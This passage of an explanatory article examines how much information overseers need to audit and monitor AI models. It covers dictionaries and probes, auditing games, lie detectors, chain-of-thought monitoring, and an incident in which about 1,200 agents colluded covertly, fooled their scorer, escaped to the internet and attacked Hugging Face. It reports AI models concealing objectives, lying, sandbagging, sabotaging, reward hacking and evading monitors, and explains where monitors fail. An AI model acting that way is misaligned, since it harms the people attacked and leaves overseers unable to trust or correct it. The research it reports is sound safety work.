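Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows α or β for them. It also depends on the exact shape of the features. When points could vary in their distance from the centre as well as in direction, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early, and if real features look like that, the problem may never arise. But the possibility makes the number of entries an unreliable count of concepts. It also makes a falling error ambiguous, since the autoencoder could be discovering rare concepts or dividing a single concept, such as the time of day, into finer steps.

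### A cheaper tool for known questions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team had tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, which researchers fit to labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues concluded that probes took little computation and worked very well.

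Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simpler methods did about as well as dictionaries at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which dictionaries had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that a lower reconstruction error may not be a great guide to usefulness. This also weakens the argument from OpenAI's formula, because if the error matters little for an overseer's task, so does the 3,800-fold increase in compute needed to halve its reducible part.

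A probe needs one weight for each number in the layer's activity, plus the labelled examples, so the information needed to check a specific claim can grow much more slowly than the model. But somebody has to think of the question first and collect examples of both answers. A dictionary might turn up a concept nobody suspected, so it remains attractive for tasks such as searching a model for a hidden objective.

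### Hours of work for one short prompt

Circuit tracing goes beyond listing a model's concepts and tries to explain how the model uses them, one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a Claude model with a more readable substitute and graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

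The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of human effort, even though the prompts were only tens of words long.

If tracing 50 words takes three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, tracing a 5,000-word record of an AI agent's work would take 300 hours. It would take longer if distant parts of the text interact. The computation also grows. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that this kind of analysis can require a very large amount of computation, especially with bigger models. It suggests using dictionaries of about 16,000 entries instead of 262,000, which reduces the computation but produces a less detailed graph.

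These figures are from early 2025 and describe people working mostly by hand with a new tool, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much work the same analysis will take later.

### Labels written by a language model

AI systems can save human effort by naming the entries. A person who spent one minute on each of 16 million entries, eight hours a day, would need 91 years. A language model can read the passages that activate an entry and propose a label. Another model then uses the label to predict where the entry will activate in new text, and researchers compare the predictions with the actual activations. The study of text embeddings used two OpenAI models to score its labels this way. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of entries and is easy to run in parallel.

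Making sure that the labels are right is harder. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score in an earlier automated test, even though the entry did not activate on most uses of the word. Labels scored well on the test if they covered the cases where an entry activates, and lost little for also covering cases where it doesn't. Checking properly for labels that are too broad was extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the predictor, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

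They also tried a method that needs much less computation, which describes each entry by short word patterns with gaps. To test it, they ran GPT-2 small, an older and far smaller model, with every dictionary entry replaced by a prediction from its description. In the best case, the model did better than one that guesses each token from the previous token alone, which is a very weak baseline. The descriptions missed most of what the dictionary had captured. Word patterns are crude explanations, and English labels written by a current model should do better, but the test is good because it penalises labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow.

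### Reading only the relevant entries

An overseer with a specific question doesn't need to read most of the labels. Gao and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand, chose some words that would count as the behaviour of interest and some that wouldn't, and calculated how strongly each entry pushed the model towards one set or the other. They then read only the entries with the strongest effect. In a dictionary of 131,072 entries for GPT-2 small, they quickly found entries for profanity and for sexual content involving children.

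The amount an auditor has to read grows with the scope of the question, not the size of the dictionary. If 32 entries are active per token, a passage of 50 tokens involves at most 1,600 activations, whether the dictionary has a hundred thousand entries or a billion. The dictionary still has to be trained, but computers do that work, and many auditors can share the result.

However, this only works if the dictionary contains the right entry and the overseer has a prompt that brings out the behaviour. When Gao and colleagues forced the profanity entry to negative values, the model swore much less but still sometimes swore when copying from the prompt. It would therefore have been a mistake to certify the model as free of profanity because that entry was off. Finding an entry for a concept is good evidence that the model represents it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it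 doesn't.

### Models built to be readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to interpret a model after it has been trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead build a list of concepts into the model from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. It then trained a program to mark which concepts appear in a piece of text, and used it to label over a trillion tokens. Its language model, Steerling, learned to predict these labels along with the text. Just before the model chooses its words, its internal activity passes through a concept module, which splits each word's score into contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts of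 the activity. The contributions add up exactly to the score, so a user can see how much each named concept added and turn it up or down.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of two designs, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale, although people often assume that such constraints harm a model more as it grows. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

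All the interpretability metrics improved with computing power. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and separated named from unnamed information more cleanly. More of each prediction went through the concepts rather than the residual, the part of the model's activity outside the concepts, and the model's internal versions of the concepts matched their names more closely. Steerling-8B's module makes up 4% of its parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. Gemma Scope 2's tools are at least 11 times the size of the models they examine, though they cover every layer and Steerling's module covers only one place.

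This is the most direct evidence that readability can improve as a model grows, but Guide Labs built the model, wrote the list of concepts, defined the metrics and reported the results. Its conclusion that the model becomes easier to understand is limited to "the metrics we measure", three of which concern how well the named concepts work. A model could improve on all three while learning more and more that isn't on the list. The list has 33,000 concepts, far fewer than the 16 million entries that OpenAI found insufficient for GPT-4.

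The share of each prediction that goes through the concepts comes closest to measuring completeness, but it covers only the last step. The part of the model before the concept module is an ordinary transformer, which holds most of the parameters. A user may learn that the concept "medical advice" raised the score of a word without learning why the transformer activated that concept. The final sum would still be exact even if the model pursued a hidden objective by activating harmless concepts at the right moments.

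OpenAI's substitution test would better show how much the named concepts leave out. An independent group could replace everything unnamed in Steerling with its average value, let the model continue, and work out how much computing power it would normally take to train a model of the resulting quality. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the unnamed part matters less as the model grows.

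## Searching a model for a hidden objective

A targeted audit can check whether a model is pursuing an objective that it conceals from its developers and users. Even if the answer fits in a sentence, auditors need far more information to find it.

Researchers test this kind of audit with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used a model that exploited flaws in reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. If it scores some kinds of answer too highly, the language model can learn to produce them whether or not they help anyone.

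Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model so that others could practise auditing it. They used invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour to teach it the objective, then trained it not to disclose that objective. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, count 52 behaviours that serve this one objective.

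*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. When Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent suspected from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that the rebuilt model withstands attempts to expose it through conversation alone.

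If the training data include documents that describe the behaviour, an auditor who can search the data only has to find those documents. An auditor who can only talk to the model has to spot a pattern across many answers, and the model has learned not to explain it. A description of the objective would be equally short in both cases, but the second auditor has to go through much more evidence to find the objective.

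Sometimes even broad access isn't enough. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The auditors had to identify those two, which takes five bits of information, one yes or no for each model. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding abilities. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

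### Ten answers for a thousand behaviours

Suppose an auditor knows that a model has exactly one of 1,000 listed behaviours. If every question splits the remaining list in half, 10 perfectly reliable yes/no answers are enough to identify it, because 2^10 = 1,024. A list of a million behaviours takes only 20 answers.

Few real tests split the list in half, though. A conversation designed to bring out flattery reveals little about whether the model invents citations. An auditor who has to test the behaviours one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, and a list twice as long takes twice as many. A clue that points to a general area, such as politics or programming, therefore helps by ruling out much of the list at once.

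Real answers are also noisy. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it provides at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Even with ideal questions, getting the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the objective takes about 10 / (1 − H(e)) answers.

| Answers that are right | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
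| 91% | 0.56 | 18 |
| 65% | 0.066 | 150 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 8,600 |

The last three accuracies are real ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. The best of these reached 91% on a very capable model that had instructions to lie. On models trained to lie, two detectors had median accuracies of 65% and 52%. (These figures average the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, and the table treats both kinds of error as equally common.)

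The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume independent errors. A detector that misreads a model once will probably misread it again on a similar question, so 8,600 answers from a poor detector may be no more informative than a few dozen with independent errors.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. If an auditor has a separate test for each of the 1,000 behaviours, and each test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the tests will flag about ten behaviours that the model doesn't have. Questions about the list also can't identify a behaviour that isn't on it, however many the auditor asks.

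### AuditBench's 56 models

AuditBench turns the auditing game into a test that researchers can repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user. Others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

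An AI agent investigates each model, writing up to 25,000 tokens, and finishes with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another AI model judges that any of the guesses matches that behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of nearly 12,000 investigations. Human auditors couldn't have done this, partly because they can investigate each model only once before they know the answer.

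The agent doesn't get to see the list of 14 behaviours. Somebody who had the list could choose ten of them at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model at all. No tool in the study did that well:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many settings in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
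| Many forced beginnings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjustments to the model's activity that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second AI model to write up to 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write those prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. Asking the model being audited to write the user's message helps because the model may imitate its training data. For example, the models that praise Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent an idea of what to test.

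Access to the model's internals mattered less than in Anthropic's original game. For models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confessing, tools that use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The tools did help with some behaviours. On one of the models that are sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 attempts without extra tools, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that write many prompts.

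The success rate depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although every model had the same number of parameters. The behaviour was easier to find in models trained on documents than in those trained on example conversations. Before any training against confessing, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The stronger version of that training reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%. An overseer can therefore learn little from a model's size about how hard it will be to audit.

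### Good evidence that doesn't help

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They checked separately whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour, and found that useful output often failed to improve the agent's investigations.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool it had, and it never asked the model to continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. Other tools distracted it. When the agent had Petri's reports, it tested the model about a third as often as it otherwise would, and in half of those runs it used its tests to follow up ideas from the reports. The adjustments towards honesty often made models admit to problems they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

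The agent also misread good evidence. One of the 14 behaviours is to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery. Another group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found concepts related to competitive programming, and the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

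The tools affect the information requirement because an overseer has to read whatever they produce. A hundred pages of output with one useful line may leave the overseer worse off than no output. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as their agent, and they think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Auditing with many agents

Anthropic's investigator agent solved the original hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling requires a way to recognise the right answer. If ten independent agents each succeed 13% of the time, at least one will be right in about 75% of cases, but usually eight or nine others will be wrong. Anthropic warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used to test it.

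A second Anthropic agent starts with the name of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap between 13% and 88% fits the idea that most of the effort goes into working out what to look for.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A human auditor then identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

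Two hours allowed less than four seconds per transcript, so the auditor read only some of those with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed just one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but combining them hid the evidence. For example, if 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, barely higher than if every transcript had scored 2.

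Ranking the transcripts preserves this evidence, and the top 20 take the same time to read whether there are 2,000 transcripts or 200,000. The amount of human work can therefore stay constant while the amount of computation grows, provided that false alarms don't fill the top of the list. That might well have happened if the saboteurs had tried to look harmless, a case Treutlein and colleagues leave for future work.

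### What happens with larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the same full audit on models of several sizes. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained 14-billion-parameter models to have AuditBench's 14 behaviours, but measured only how strongly the models showed the behaviours and how often they confessed. Comparing audits of these models with audits of the 70-billion-parameter models would not isolate the effect of size, because the two sets come from different developers and differ in other ways.

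Two studies have each tested a single auditing tool on models of different sizes, and in both the tool worked better on larger or more capable models. Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters, small sets of extra weights that make a model describe behaviours it has learned. They trained each adapter on many models with known behaviours, about 600 in the main experiment. With an adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters described its behaviour correctly 37.7% of the time, and one with 14 billion 77.3%. Without an adapter, the figure was below 10% at every size.

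These behaviours were of the same kinds as those the adapters were trained on. On AuditBench's behaviours, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model were right only about 10% of the time. An adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model did much better when AuditBench's agent used it as a tool. The agent succeeded in 59% of investigations, about the same as with AuditBench's own best tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the rebuilt hidden-objective model. The model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but they never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from reward models. An auditor could therefore have a list of 16 odd behaviours without knowing what connects them. The adapters also often produce reports of behaviours that a model doesn't have.

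Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But these models lied because they were instructed to. On models trained to lie, the accuracy of the three detectors that use internal activity or word probabilities fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The fourth detector, which reads the model's written reasoning, did better. All the trained models had 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow.

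If a model's failures become harder to detect, audit results may not show it. Suppose a model fails at 10 tasks out of 100 and an audit finds half of the failures, so the model appears to succeed at 95 tasks. A larger model that fails at 50 tasks also appears to succeed at 95 if the audit finds only a tenth of its failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same effect in a toy model, and calls it plausible that audits get worse with scale at finding behaviour that has been selected to evade them. One way to check would be to plant known failures in models of each size and count how many the audit finds.

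### Planted objectives and natural ones

A common objection to these tests is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The best evidence for this comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each given extra training for one narrow purpose. The study measured each model's internal activity on unrelated text before and after this training and subtracted one from the other. The difference clearly revealed what the training had been for. According to the paper, these traces are "artificially strong", and realistic training, with varied data and many objectives, would probably leave much weaker ones.

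Real auditors might also have no clean version of the model to compare it with. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar situation by training adapters on models that already had a hidden behaviour. The models described it only 8–10% of the time, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour was added later. And if nobody intended an objective, probably no document in the training data describes it, so searching the data would help much less than it helped Anthropic's agents.

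The researchers who plant behaviours mostly accept the objection. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training most resembles that of future systems. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. The researchers who replicated the hidden-objective model, several of whom co-wrote the original study, defend it more. They argue that the model is realistic because leading models are already known to exploit flaws in reward models, and because this one applies its objective in situations its training didn't cover.

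Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform never has to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decided to underperform might. Cooney and colleagues suggest that some planted falsehoods may not be lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any sense that it is false, and in either case a lie detector would have no lie to detect. In seven families of models with planted behaviours, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

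Audits do sometimes find behaviours that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many other behaviours the agent missed, because a complete list exists only for planted behaviours.

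## Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models trained to lie. The most accurate detector reads a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts.

The chain of thought appeals to overseers because it is much smaller than the computation behind it. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token does about 2 trillion arithmetic operations per token, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 quadrillion operations. Nobody could read a record of those operations, but the text is about 750 words and takes about three minutes to read.

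There is also reason to expect the text to be informative. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. To carry out more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a plan takes 50 steps that each depend on the last, and the model can carry out only ten between tokens, some of the plan has to pass through the text.

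Reading a model's written reasoning reduces the other information needed to monitor it only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. They used a language model to score the reasoning of several leading models, and the scores were high.

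A chain of thought can do well on both measures and still mislead. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours answer C. The model chooses C for that reason, but writes a sound argument for C that never mentions the professor. A reader could follow the argument and reach the same answer without learning why the model chose it.

### Reading for 30,000 agents

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second and a person reads 5, reading everything as it is written would take 300,000 people at a time, or 900,000 across three eight-hour shifts.

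The figure of 50 tokens a second is an assumption, and probably too high. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly one every 80 seconds for each agent. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would produce 4,000 tokens per decision, and agents also spend time waiting for their tools. But even at a tenth of that speed, Anthropic would need one reader for every agent.

AI monitors make the volume of text manageable. A monitor that is as large as the agent and reads each token once roughly doubles the total computation. A monitor a tenth of the size adds about a tenth. In both cases, the added computation grows in proportion to the text. It grows faster if the monitor starts again from the beginning after every action. If an agent takes 200 actions of 500 tokens each, such a monitor reads about 10 million tokens instead of 100,000. Storing the results of earlier reading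 avoids most of this extra computation.

Monitoring seems to take a manageable share of computing power, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, or about 12% when counting only research and development driven by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6–12% as safety monitoring. If Mint's broader wording is right, monitoring took only part of that share.

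According to Mint, a monitor at Anthropic checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People receive only about 50 of these a week. If each takes an hour to read, reviewing them is little more than one full-time job, and Anthropic could keep the number at 50 however many agents it runs.

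But a fixed number of escalations doesn't measure how many cases deserved one. Anthropic could estimate this by having people read a random sample of the other transcripts. If they read 300 and found none worrying, the 3/n rule would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the rest are worrying, which still allows up to about 1,000 a week.

Outside overseers may not get a model's written reasoning at all, because companies often show users only a summary of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

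### Measuring monitorability

It is harder to establish whether the written reasoning reflects what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI tests this with evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which builds on that study, defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer a property of interest from the available reasoning. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so a score for one pair may not hold for another.

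In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. OpenAI describes three types:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses tasks with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
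- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², is in its simplest form the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones scores 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores zero, and deciding by coin toss scores 0.25.

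Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have behaved the same way without the intervention. If a model cheats on 67% of tasks after an intervention and on 15% without it, the intervention causes only (67 − 15) / 67, or about 78%, of the cheating that follows it. A monitor that flags 78% of that cheating therefore gets the maximum true-positive score.

OpenAI's researchers found in 2025, and again with Astra, that models generally become easier to monitor as they write longer chains of thought. Monitors that can read the reasoning also do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and final answers. This limits how much reading an overseer can save, because shorter reasoning usually reveals less.

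### How well self-explanations predict behaviour

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, a model judges from a patient's details whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

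Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

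This is a useful gain from a few sentences of text, but most of the errors remain. Some are unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For one version of Google's Gemma 3, even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only 91%, but the actual figure was 35%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

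Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5) that had given the same answer. NSG was higher with the model's own explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a model that knew only the question and the answer could have provided most of the benefit.

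NSG rose steadily with model size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. More reasoning brought only limited gains. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding about longer chains of thought, because OpenAI measured whether a monitor could detect particular behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues measured how well an explanation carries over to other cases. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to hide anything, and they leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

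### Training that rewards something else

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, can cause a model's written reasoning to stop matching its behaviour. Earlier studies found that training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that a faulty reward can have a similar effect even if nobody trains on the reasoning.

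Three open models trained on tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model had to write a program that passed every test, but earned the reward only if the program passed some tests and failed others. A control version of each model trained on the correct reward.

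By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards showed the rewarded behavior in 59% to 100% of cases, while the control versions showed it in about 5% on average. The monitor caught only 18% of the cases where the behavior occurred. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. The average g-mean² was 0.13 on one version of the measure and 0.17 on the other, both below the score of a coin toss, mainly because the monitor flagged so little.

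Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what is in the prompt, whatever they have learned to do from the reward. To address this, they have a language model look at training examples, guess what is being rewarded, and add that description to the prompt. This raised g-mean² by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on the version, and models began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution".

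Exceeding a word limit or favouring Gemini takes no planning, so these models had no need to write anything down. The result is weak evidence about misbehaviour that takes many steps, though many harmful habits, such as flattery, take no planning either. Real rewards also rarely contradict the instructions so completely.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, without using a monitor. This restored useful information to reasoning that earlier training had compressed or made evasive. *Learning to Be Monitored* cautions that such a reward can also encourage text irrelevant to what the monitor is meant to detect.

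### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

Most of the decrease occurred because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer chains.

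The gap did not close in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra scored higher than Sol overall when monitors saw only actions and answers, but generally lower when they saw everything, as OpenAI's own monitors do.

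Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested both models on competition mathematics problems, requiring them to answer immediately. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol did so on problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data. If the figure is roughly right, the argument that long plans have to pass through the written reasoning still holds, but only for much longer plans than before.

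OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. It also expects that highly destructive actions would usually be incriminating enough on their own. Subtle cases are harder to detect. For example, deliberately poor work on safety research looks just like an honest mistake if a monitor has access only to the actions.

OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra, because its tests indicated that the model is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, one of OpenAI's monitors did the flagging, and Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol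 and 85 for Astra. Any gap in detection is probably smaller for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, but the flag counts alone aren't enough to establish that Astra misbehaves less.

The cause of the decline is only partly known. Astra's control over what it writes in its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, an increase OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture do not explain the increase.

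Architecture may matter more in future models. Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can carry out more steps of reasoning without writing them down. The safety experts Fortune quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI and going further. Some experimental models use lists of numbers instead of words for their intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that such designs limit what overseers can see even if nothing in training encourages concealment.

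A company could recover some monitorability by making a model reason at greater length, but its answers would be slower and more expensive. Monitoring costs would also rise, but only in proportion to the extra text. If the reasoning no longer appears in the text, adding monitors won't help, and an overseer has to rely on the model's actions or on its internal activity, which is much harder to interpret. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal activity. It also promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gives no figure for that limit.

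## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning helps only if somebody runs it. OpenAI wasn't running one in July 2026, when it tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and some of these agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them, got access to the internet, and from 11 to 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day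 and announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI investigated and also let three outside researchers examine the records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI and how much of it they could check.

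### More text than three people could read

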